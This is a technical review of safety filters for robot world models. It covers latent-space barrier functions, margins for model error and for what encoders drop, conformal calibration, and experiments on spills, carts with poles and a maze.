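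The most likely benefit is that the model learned how lifting the pan affects the temperature, though Kim and colleagues could not separate this from an improvement in the latent state. The test was also easy, because lifting was the right response in every trial, so a fallback policy that always lifted the pan would also have scored 100%.

This kind of training works only if the deployed sensors provide some information about the hidden quantity. With a squared-error loss, the best forecast of the infrared image is the average of all infrared images consistent with the camera's history. If the pan's height or a patch of melted wax shifts this average, encoding it improves the forecast. If hot and cold wax produced the same camera histories, the average would be the same for both, and training could not teach the encoder to distinguish them.

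Tan and colleagues tried to read the current contact force from models trained on real robot recordings and tested on new tasks. A model that received force measurements and also had to predict them scored 0.88. A model that received them but predicted only its own latent states scored −0.16. The same encoder scored 0.91 before any training, so training had removed force information. A model that had to predict force from a small greyscale image, without receiving force measurements, scored −0.21. Images showed enough of the contact for touch prediction to help in the simulation, but apparently not in these recordings.

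A model may encode a quantity but use it wrongly in its forecasts. One of the simulated models encoded drag well when objects were gliding, but predicted that objects with more drag would slide further.

Other methods also use extra information only during training. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a more accurate world model with additional sensors and uses it to train a policy that will not have those sensors when deployed. *PIGDreamer* (2025) trains a model with ordinary sensors to match the internal states of a better-informed model, which also predicts safety costs.

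A simpler approach is to train an expert with access to the full state and have the robot's policy imitate it. Song and colleagues point out that this fails when the agent has to gather information. An expert that receives the state of the brakes as input gains nothing by checking the warning lamp, so a policy that copies the expert will not learn to check it either. In their walking experiments, imitation also became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added more motor noise.

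### More caution at run time

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and adjusted the predicted spill probability above which the arm stops. They set this threshold by conformal calibration, using the 50 recorded spills as held-out examples, so that about 12% of spill-causing action sequences would still get through. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch, but only 0.02 for the camera-only model because it had given some real spills a very low probability.

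They then tested each filter 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Filter | Stopped with filled bottle | Stopped with empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 86% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 86% | 40% |

After calibration, both filters prevented most spills, but the camera-only filter also stopped 82% of harmless movements. A filter with no information about the bottle's contents would have to stop about 88% of movements, whether the bottle was filled or empty, to meet the 12% target, so the camera-only filter did only slightly better. Calibration made it more cautious but gave it no information about the contents, so it still treated filled and empty bottles almost alike.

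Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use more selective caution. In their example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the egg may flip over depending on its mass and the amount of oil, neither of which the robot observes. Their filter judges each action by its worst plausible outcome instead of its average one. It searches for that outcome near the model's prediction and excludes latent states unlike those in the training data. In tests on a real arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

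The worst case still comes from the learned model. If the training data contain no oily spatulas, the model may not predict that the egg could slide too fast. If the data do contain some, the filter still can't detect whether the current spatula is oily, so it may reject a movement that would be safe on a dry one.

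## When does a guarantee proved in latent space hold in the physical system?

A guarantee proved in latent space holds in the physical system only if the designer includes two margins. One covers the latent model's prediction error, and engineers have long used it. The other covers differences in true safety among reachable states that share a latent state. The designer needs this second margin because the physical system can become less and less safe even when the latent model has no prediction error. No margin is large enough if safety can fall without limit among states that share a latent state.

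### Barrier functions

Suppose a controller sets the speed v of a cart that rolls towards a wall at distance d. The limit v ≤ αd prevents a collision. With α = 2 per second, the cart may move at up to 2 metres per second when it is a metre from the wall, and up to 0.2 when it is 10 centimetres away. Since d shrinks at a rate of at most αd, the distance after time t is at least d(0)·e^{−αt}, which is never negative.

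A *barrier function* h generalises this. It is non-negative only in an allowed region, and at every state the controller has an action for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the controller always picks such an action, h can fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The allowed region is then *forward invariant*, meaning that trajectories that start in it never leave. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a region is forward invariant exactly when h doesn't decrease at the region's boundary, provided h is smooth and has a non-zero slope there. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which would prevent the cart from approaching the wall at all. The inequality above is less strict. If noise pushes the system slightly outside the region, h becomes negative, and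 the inequality then forces it to rise again.

A barrier function also gives a simple safety filter, which replaces the task controller's requested action with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. For the cart, the filter reduces any requested speed above αd to αd and leaves other speeds unchanged.

Distance to the wall is no longer a barrier function if the controller sets the braking force instead of the speed. A cart that moves at 10 metres per second and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second needs 10 metres to stop. If it is one metre from the wall at that speed, the distance is still positive but a crash is unavoidable. Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this by giving h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the maximum deceleration. Under full braking h stays constant, so an action that satisfies the inequality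 always exists while h ≥ 0.

This is the difference between the margin l and the safety value V. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use V itself as a barrier function, since the safest action never lowers it. On a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag, an older kind of filter, which switches completely to a safe fallback policy, prevented spills but stopped the arm from lifting the bag. With the barrier filter, the share of attempts in which the arm did the job safely rose from 38% to 80%. They note that values learned by neural networks carry no formal guarantee.

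### From the latent model to the machine

A proof that a barrier function φ(z) never becomes negative under a latent model f_z does not by itself guarantee anything about the physical system. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026), which presents a method for generating robot motions, states that its latent safe set "is not a physical forward-invariance certificate for the robot dynamics". The method therefore decodes each candidate motion and checks the result.

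Lutkus and colleagues instead measure how far the latent model is from the machine. Let f be the true dynamics, u the action that the latent controller picks, and E′(x) the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x. The *forward conjugacy error* is the smallest γ for which

‖E′(x)·f(x, u) − f_z(E(x), u)‖ ≤ γ

at every state x in the region of interest. (This γ has nothing to do with a discount factor.) The first term is the velocity at which the encoded true system moves, and the second is the velocity according to the latent model. The *backward conjugacy error* makes the comparison in physical space. It translates the latent velocity into the smallest physical velocity that would produce it, and measures the distance from the true one.

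Suppose φ satisfies the barrier inequality under the latent model and its slope is at most L. When the machine moves, the value φ(E(x)) changes at the rate the latent model predicts, plus an error of at most Lγ. Therefore

d/dt φ(E(x)) ≥ −α·φ(E(x)) − Lγ.

The value can now drop below zero, but it can't fall past −Lγ/α, because the right-hand side is zero there. The set of states with φ(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α is therefore forward invariant for the real machine. For these states to be safe as well, the theorem requires that every latent state with φ(z) ≥ −Lγ/α lie in the *induced latent safe set*, the latent states to which the encoder maps no unsafe state. It also assumes that this set of latent states is closed, bounded and not empty.

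The margin Lγ/α, unlike the bound Hε on failure probabilities, does not grow with time, because the barrier inequality keeps pushing φ back up. But γ, like ε, is a maximum, so a low average error does not bound it.

In one case study, Lutkus and colleagues simulate two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One drives straight at constant speed, and the agent controls the other. A hand-designed encoder reduces the six-number state to the two coordinates of the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. The latent model ignores a disturbance with a speed of up to 1, so γ = 1. The barrier function is the distance between the vehicles minus a constant, so L = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1/2, so the designer has to set the constant to 5 instead of 4.5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles toward each other, yet the controlled one reached its goal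 without coming closer than 4.5 units.

This case is easy because the encoder keeps the distance, the only quantity on which safety depends, so each fiber is either completely safe or completely unsafe. Learned encoders are not guaranteed to separate safe and unsafe states this way, and they tend to have larger margins. In a second study, Lutkus and colleagues trained an encoder with two outputs for a cart that balances a pole, and used a function that should shrink towards zero as the pole settles. The theory covered starting states with values up to 6.71, but it guaranteed only that the value would fall to about 3.13. They estimated the constants on a grid and do not present the result as a rigorous verification.

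The slope L can also be a problem, because a classifier trained on the labels "failed" and "not failed" jumps at the boundary between them. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth dynamics, the slope of the safety value has an upper bound proportional to the slope of this classifier. They therefore penalise steep classifier slopes during training to get a more useful filter. By the formula Lγ/α, a barrier with a smaller slope also needs a smaller margin for the same model error.

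*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the current mismatch between a hand-built model and the system it simplifies. The method steers a simulated quadrotor using a barrier function designed for a much simpler model. The margin can shrink when the two systems agree closely, but the filter needs equations for both, which a robot that learns from camera images doesn't have.

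### A margin for what the encoder drops

The induced latent safe set excludes a latent state if any unsafe state maps to it, even if the machine can never reach that unsafe state. The fiber defect that Mootz and colleagues use counts only reachable states.

Let h(x) be the true safety of a physical state, negative when the state is unsafe. On each fiber, choose a reachable reference state x_z. The fiber defect is

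D(z) = sup over reachable x with E(x) = z of h(x_z) − h(x).

Let D be its largest value over all reachable fibers. Suppose that D is finite, that φ satisfies the conditions for the margin Lγ/α, and that φ is *calibrated*, meaning that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) on every reachable fiber. If the machine starts with φ(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

At any moment, the machine is in some reachable state x with latent state z. By the definition of the defect, h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z). Calibration gives h(x_z) ≥ φ(z), so h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z). Since φ(z) never falls below −Lγ/α and D(z) is at most D, it follows that h(x) ≥ −Lγ/α − D.

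The lower limit on h is negative, so the theorem allows the machine to become unsafe by a limited amount. Mootz and colleagues therefore call the theorem a robustness statement. To turn it into a safety guarantee, the designer replaces φ with φ − (Lγ/α + D) and checks that the new function also satisfies the barrier inequality. If it does, the machine stays where φ(z) ≥ D, so h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ 0. The check can fail because the controller must be able to stop φ from falling near the new boundary, where φ is still well above zero. The larger the margins, the more often this is impossible.

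### Two systems with the same barrier reading

Mootz and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with one pair of equations:

dx₁/dt = u,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − a·x₂.

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. The latent model dz/dt = u is exact, which means γ = 0. The true safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the latent barrier function is φ(z) = 1 − z. The agent takes no action, and the system starts with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. Since x₁ never changes, φ stays at 0.5.

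With a = 0.8, the hidden coordinate x₂ approaches 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 from any starting point, so it never exceeds 0.8. If the reference state has x₂ = 0, its safety is 0.5 and the defect is 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. True safety therefore never falls below 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This bound is exact because a system that starts at x₂ = 0.8 has an initial safety of 0.1.

Every fiber contains unsafe states with a large x₂, so the induced latent safe set is empty and the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues guarantees nothing unless the designer first restricts the problem to reachable states.

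Other values of a change the result without changing the barrier:

| Hidden rate a | Latent barrier φ | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | none | infinite | none |

In the third row, the system becomes unsafe even though the hidden coordinate is stable and the defect is finite. A stable hidden coordinate guarantees that a sufficient margin exists, but the filter may not include it.

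Computing the defect exactly requires knowing which states are reachable, but Mootz and colleagues also prove a bound that requires less information. If the hidden coordinates start within a distance V₀ of zero, contract at a rate of at least a, and are pushed by the visible coordinates by at most κ, they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. Two states on the same fiber are then at most twice that distance apart. For a = 0.8, this gives a maximum fiber width of 2(0.8 + 0.625) = 2.85 and a defect of at most 1.425. The true defect is 0.4, and using the bound of 1.425 in its place would lose the guarantee.

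Let a = −0.2, so that x₂ grows by itself, and let x₁ start at 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, nothing moves and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it equals 0.01·e^{0.2t}. The system becomes unsafe at about t = 26, and by t = 50, h is about −109. In both runs the latent state and the action stay at 0, and the latent model's predictions are exact. Any monitor that uses only the history of latent states and actions therefore gives the same output for both runs. A certificate must never overstate true safety, so its value at z = 0 would have to lie below every value that h takes in the unsafe run. No certificate can exist, because those values have no lower limit.

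The forward conjugacy error is zero in this system, but the backward error is not. In physical space, the latent model implies that x₂ stays constant, so the backward error equals the speed of x₂, which grows without limit. An engineer who can measure the full state during testing could therefore detect the problem.

The impossibility depends on three properties of the hidden coordinate:

- *It is invisible.* If the first equation were dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂, with c not zero, a monitor could calculate x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c from the motion of the latent state. With a small c this is hard in practice. For c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the measured velocity becomes an error of 2 in x₂.
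- *It is unstable.* If it decays, it stays within limits, as it does when a = 0.8.
- *The harm has no limit.* If the harm levels off, as it does when tanh(x₂) replaces x₂ in the formula for h, a finite margin covers it and a certificate exists.

A certificate can exist and still be useless. For example, if the model merges the cart that has working brakes with the one that doesn't, the defect is finite, but a filter that relies on a certificate must reject both carts.

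### The condition for linear systems

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give an exact condition for a finite margin to exist. The system is dx/dt = Ax + Bu with z = Cx, and h is a linear function of x plus a constant. Some directions in the state space may never affect z, and within these unseen directions some modes decay and others grow. Safety is *safety-detectable* if h does not depend on any unseen growing mode.

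If safety-detectability holds, the fiber defect is finite and every calibrated barrier function carries over to the physical system with a finite margin. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists, and no continuous calibrated barrier function has a finite defect. Safety-detectability is a weaker condition than the one Toso and colleagues need to bring a system to rest, because an encoder may drop a growing mode if safety doesn't depend on it.

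No certificate is possible in the second case. Let x(t) be any trajectory, and let d be a small unseen displacement that grows and affects h. Suppose one copy of the system starts at x(0) + d and another at x(0) − d. As in the lemma by Toso and colleagues, all three runs have the same latent states, so no controller that relies on those states can stop the displacements from growing. Because h is linear, the displacement lowers h in one copy by as much as it raises it in the other. At each moment the certificate must be no higher than the lower of the two copies' h values, which falls without limit over time. But the latent states stay in a bounded region, and the certificate, being continuous, can't fall without limit there.

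The theorem assumes that the starting states and the visible part of the state stay within bounds. It also assumes that the hidden part of A has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis, which means that no hidden mode lies on the border between growth and decay. For the impossibility result, the starting states must also include a small ball around a state from which h does not rise without limit.

The last assumption excludes a common case, a frictionless cart that rolls at constant speed. Mootz and colleagues consider a cart with a pole and an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. In two simulated runs, the pole starts at an angle of 0.1 radians. One cart starts at rest in the centre, and the other starts 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories are identical, but the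 carts leave the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds. The hidden position can again grow without limit, though not exponentially, so no certificate exists.

When the assumptions hold, an engineer who knows A and C can check the condition before training a policy or designing a barrier function. Nobody has these matrices for a neural network that encodes camera images.

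### Learned encoders for a cart with a pole

To test whether the defect is informative for learned encoders, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small networks that compress the four state variables of the cart and pole into two numbers. All 60 learned to predict the latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. For 30, a third loss, the *safety readout*, required that a linear function of the latent state recover the cart's position. The two groups used the same data and matching random seeds.

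Both groups imitated the expert equally well. One plain encoder let the cart leave the track, and the analysis below excludes it.

| Measure | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in the recovered cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Range of latent-model error | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Mean latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
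| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as usable if the barrier function's highest value exceeds the estimated margin Lγ/α + D, because the theorem could then guarantee safety in at least some states. Latent-model error can't be used to identify the encoders with a usable bound, which have slightly higher error on average than the others. The estimated defects of the two groups, however, do not overlap. In the plain encoders, a cart near the centre of the track and one about 1.5 metres away could have almost the same latent state.

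The large gap is partly by design, since safety depends only on the cart's position, which is exactly what the readout loss trains the encoder to keep. The usual measure of model quality did not reveal the gap, which is a less obvious result. The number of usable bounds also depends on α, which the designer chooses. With the safety readout, 3 of 30 bounds were usable at α = 1, 19 at α = 2 and all 30 at α = 8. No plain encoder had a usable bound at any of these settings.

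All 59 encoders in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the difference is in what the theorem can guarantee, not in how the controllers behaved. The excluded encoder did fail in one of its five runs, when the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier function was still at 0.26. Its defect, estimated from the other four runs, was 0.75, while its barrier function never exceeded 0.28.

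Mootz and colleagues say that these numbers are estimates and do not certify anything. They estimated the defect from visited states with nearly equal latent states and from a search along each fiber, and either method can overestimate or underestimate it. Training used the true states, their rates of change and an expert with full information, none of which an image-based world model has. The theory covers only static encoders, not those that also use the previous latent state. They did not build a safety filter in any of the experiments.

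### Uncertain measurements and sets of outcomes

Even a good encoder receives imperfect measurements. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, therefore encode a whole set of states that the true state could be in, and use the lowest barrier value over the resulting latent set. The set consists of a centre c plus any combination of fixed vectors g_j with weights between −1 and 1. For a linear barrier function φ(z) = w·z + b, its lowest value is

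w·c + b − (|w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + …).

In one simulation, a quadrotor carries a load on a rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide. The encoder compresses 16 state variables into 8 numbers. The controller that used the whole set passed through without a collision in all five scenarios. With only the central estimate it succeeded once, and with the central estimate minus a fixed margin, twice. In 4.1% of all evaluations, the central estimate was safe although part of the set was unsafe. The fixed margin did poorly because the margin needed was on average 12 times as large for vertical clearance as for the swing of the load.

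Five runs is a small sample, and the controller that used the central estimate failed in the easiest scenario but passed a harder one. The formal guarantee is also incomplete. The largest conjugacy error was 2.46, and after Wu and colleagues subtracted its effect, the remaining margin was negative for all three barrier functions. The method also doesn't measure the fiber defect. It covers uncertainty that shrinks with better sensors, but the encoder alone determines which states share a latent state.

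Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, deal with the fibers directly. Their latent model predicts a set of outcomes rather than one. They divide the latent space into cells and build a conservative model of the moves between them, as is common in verification. This model includes every move that the latent model allows and marks every cell that an unsafe state might map to. If all paths from a cell reach the goal without passing through a marked cell, then with confidence 1 − δ every physical state that maps to that cell also reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. In the experiments, δ was 0.00001.

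The largest test used a robot with 26 state variables, two for position and 24 for distance readings, which the encoder compressed into two. The method verified about 48% of the latent space. One cell near an obstacle contained both a state from which the robot completed its task and one from which it did not, so no sound method could have verified that cell.

Reed and colleagues' proof requires convex encoders, which limits what the latent state can represent. It also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and free of noise, and that the data are sufficient to learn an accurate model. The method can check a given controller but cannot yet design one.

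### Probabilistic guarantees from camera images

For world models that learn from images, nobody can compute the largest conjugacy error over all physical states. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration instead. The method records the latent model's errors on held-out transitions and sets a limit that a new error exceeds with probability at most δ/T, where T is the number of planned steps. The planner then calculates a tube around its planned path, wide enough for all errors within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the encoded true states stay inside the tube for the whole plan.

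In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. The method obeyed the limit in 94% of trials, compared with 25% to 31% when the planner used the same model and constraint without the tube. In a task with a rope and an obstacle, the method obeyed the constraint in 100% of trials, compared with 69% to 78% without the tube. On a simpler arm, all planners that included the constraint were safe in every trial. Each task had about 35 trials.

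The guarantee assumes that errors during execution follow the same pattern as the calibration errors. A planner can break this assumption by choosing unusual actions, so Nath and colleagues calibrate on varied, randomised runs and keep the tube within the familiar part of the latent space. The theorem covers only latent states, so a separate classifier identifies which of them violate the physical constraint. Its threshold is set so that it misses about a fraction δ of the violating images in a calibration set. The classifier still makes mistakes when a latent state corresponds to both safe and unsafe physical states, and the calibration limits how often it misses violating images only for images like those in that set.

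## How can a representation be tested and repaired for safety?

Engineers can test a representation by counting how often it groups safe actions with dangerous ones, and they can sometimes repair it by training a second encoder on safety labels. In a simulated maze, a filter with such an encoder let the planner reach 72% of its goals, compared with 39% when the filter used the planner's own latent state. The repair works only if the observations show the hazard and the training data contain examples of it.

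The fiber defect is hard to use for this purpose because it requires the true state and a numerical safety function. If states are labeled only "safe" or "hazard", the defect reaches its maximum as soon as one fiber contains both, so it cannot rank encoders. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues replace it with a quantity that engineers can count in recorded data.

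### Counting the overlap

The data consist of *transitions*, each with a latent state, the action the agent took and a label. The label is "hazard" if the system fails during the action, or if a backup policy such as braking can't prevent a failure afterwards. Otherwise it is "safe".

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so we can't tell directly from the data that a fiber contains both labels. Mootz and colleagues therefore sort similar latent states into groups and similar actions into bins. The actions need bins because a push to the left may be safe where a push to the right is not. A *cell* is one group of latent states combined with one bin of actions, and the *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

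Suppose a data set has 100 safe transitions and 42 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 40 |
| D | 5 | 0 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 15)/100 = 0.45. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both B and C to refuse all 42 hazards, so it also refuses their 45 safe transitions. It can accept every other cell, so the lowest possible share of refused safe transitions is 45%.

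The general proof is the same. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, so it refuses at least

(sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of all a_j)

of the safe transitions, which is the overlap.

The minimum applies only to filters that accept no recorded hazard. In the example, a filter that accepts cell B lets through 2 of 42 hazards and refuses 15% of safe transitions instead of 45%. The minimum also doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can accept some transitions in a cell and refuse others as long as their latent states or actions differ.

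Overlap depends on cell size, ranging from 0 when each transition has its own cell to 1 when all transitions share one. It is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with equally fine cells, but a single value means little. It also can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the data. If a model without the lamp puts all braking carts in one cell, the overlap there is 1 when the recordings include a faulty cart and 0 when they don't.

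### What conformal calibration promises

A practical filter gives each proposed action a danger score and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold τ. *Conformal calibration* sets τ using n hazards held out from training both the encoder and the classifier. To accept at most a fraction δ of hazards, the designer multiplies δ by n + 1, rounds down to a whole number k, and sets τ to the k-th lowest of the n hazard scores.

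The method assumes that the new hazard and the calibration hazards are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new hazard's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is among the k lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1) ≤ δ. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point out that the method needs no assumptions about the learned model or the shape of the data distribution.

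The guarantee therefore holds even for a filter with almost no information about the hazard, like the camera-only filter in the rice experiment. If scores cannot tie, the miss rate is also at least δ − 1/(n + 1), so a better encoder barely changes the overall miss rate after calibration. However, it can greatly reduce the number of needless refusals.

The bound applies to the miss rate averaged over possible calibration sets. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the miss rate for a single set follows a beta distribution if the examples are independent and have no tied scores. With 50 calibration hazards and δ = 0.02, the mean miss rate is just below 2%, but the designer has an 8% chance of drawing a set that gives a miss rate above 5%.

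The miss rate is also an average over types of hazard. If one hazard in ten is a collision with a movable block and the rest are collisions with walls, a filter that misses 20% of the block hazards and none of the wall hazards still has a miss rate of 2%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that no useful method can guarantee the target rate for every individual input without assumptions about the data. A separate guarantee is possible for large groups that the designer can name in advance.

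Finally, the bound applies to each hazard separately. If a planner proposes ten hazards in one run and each has a 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 20%.

### Three filters for one maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. Each episode has a block in one of the maze's seven free cells. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and velocity. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter rejects it, the ball brakes instead. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the transitions were hazards.

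The filters differ in where the safety labels enter the training:

- *Planner's latent state.* The world model trains without safety labels, using next-latent prediction and an inverse dynamics loss. A classifier then learns the labels from its latent state.
- *Joint training.* The same world model also has to predict the safety labels during training, and the planner's filter uses the resulting latent state.
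- *Separate safety encoder.* The original world model stays unchanged. A second encoder learns from the safety labels and the time the ball needs to brake, and only the filter uses it.

Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes to test directly whether an encoder keeps information about the block's position. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball, velocity, goal and action, and differ only in where the block is. The action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action where it is hazardous and accepts it where it is safe.

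| Measure, with δ = 0.02 for the filters | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the filter on the planner's latent state missed block hazards about eight times as often as hazards in general. The three filters would seem equally safe from their overall miss rates alone.

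The scene pairs show that the planner's encoder had dropped the block, even though it was visible in the images. In the planner's latent state, the distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. With the separate encoder, the two scenes of a pair were almost as far apart as scenes from different pairs.

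The overlap values depend on the number of groups of latent states, set to 100 above, but the separate encoder keeps its advantage with 50 or 200 groups. With 50 groups, its overlap was 0.52 to 0.54, compared with at least 0.97 for the other two encoders. With 200 groups, it was 0.37, compared with at least 0.78. The other two encoders swapped rank between these settings, so their small difference in overlap means little.

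Refusals are harder to interpret, because a high refusal rate can come from a weak classifier as well as from a poor representation. A reference filter that received the full simulator state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. Its input was complete, so the classifier must have used it poorly. The scene pairs help to distinguish these two causes. The separate encoder's advantage also depends on how strict the target is. At δ = 0.002, its filter refused 28% of safe actions and the other two refused about 65%, while at δ = 0.2 all three refused about 4%.

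Mootz and colleagues then ran the same planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. The block did not separate the ball from its goal in 109 of them. The table gives goals and stops as shares of these 109 episodes, and contacts as shares of all 150.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full simulator state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
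| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder preserved the planner's success rate and prevented most contacts, but it allowed more wall contacts than any other filter. This may be partly because the other two latent filters stopped the ball in most episodes, and a stopped ball can't hit anything. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the full-state filter stopped the ball as often as the separate encoder did and had half as many wall contacts. The counts are small, since 6% of 150 episodes is nine. The calibration also used random actions, so its 2% bound does not cover the actions a planner proposes.

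The comparison does not isolate the effect of separate training. The safety encoder is a convolutional network, while the other two are vision transformers, and only the safety encoder learned from braking times. Mootz and colleagues trained it three times and the other two once each. A different architecture or a heavier weight on the safety labels might have improved joint training. The results also come from one environment and one world model. They are good evidence that an encoder can fail to represent a visible obstacle, but weaker evidence that a separate encoder is generally the best repair.

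### Warnings about unfamiliar situations

Some filters try to detect at run time that the world model has become unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use an *ensemble*, a group of five to ten small networks that all learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. The networks start from different random values, so they tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. Each outputs a probability distribution, and the measure of disagreement is

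u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is a version of entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same noisy outcome, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The measure therefore responds to missing knowledge but not to ordinary randomness.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold for u by conformal calibration on familiar trajectories. In their simulations, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new familiar trajectory exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar situations go unnoticed, because nobody has a representative sample of those situations.

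The filter counts any step above the threshold as a failure when it computes the safety value, so it learns to steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them. If even the fallback action exceeds the threshold, the robot stops and asks for human help.

The test has to consider the action as well as the predicted latent state. In one example, a world model had no data on a car entering a certain obstacle, so it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted latent state looked familiar, although the step that led to it was impossible. In a related test, a detector that used only latent states had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for one that used ensemble disagreement.

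In a simulated car task with few recordings near the obstacle, the warning reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 30% to 5%. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the ensemble. The share of trials in which it neither failed nor finished rose from 1% to 8%.

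Agreement between networks does not prove that a forecast is right, because networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem when they compared 50-step forecasts from image-based world models with the simulator in four simulated control tasks. Forecasts that started from unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar latent states, and disagreement between networks fell quickly while the physical error kept growing.

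A filter that counts disagreement above the threshold at even one step as a failure can still catch the initial disagreement. But forecasts that began in familiar states also became inaccurate, and their disagreement stayed low throughout.

### Warnings from observed errors

A robot can also compare each prediction with what happens next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. Their safety filter draws a ball around the next predicted latent state and uses the lowest safety value inside it. Large recent errors make the ball bigger and the filter more cautious.

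The radius q comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which doesn't require new errors to resemble old ones. It is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors so far, and after each step

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which enlarges the ball, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The long-run share of misses therefore settles at one in five. An upper limit on the radius, set from calibration runs, keeps the search close to realistic latent states.

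Cao and Bansal prove a loose bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their real robot, the bound is 56% of the steps in a ten-second run, and it holds with probability at least 75%. It does not limit how often accidents happen, and they state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

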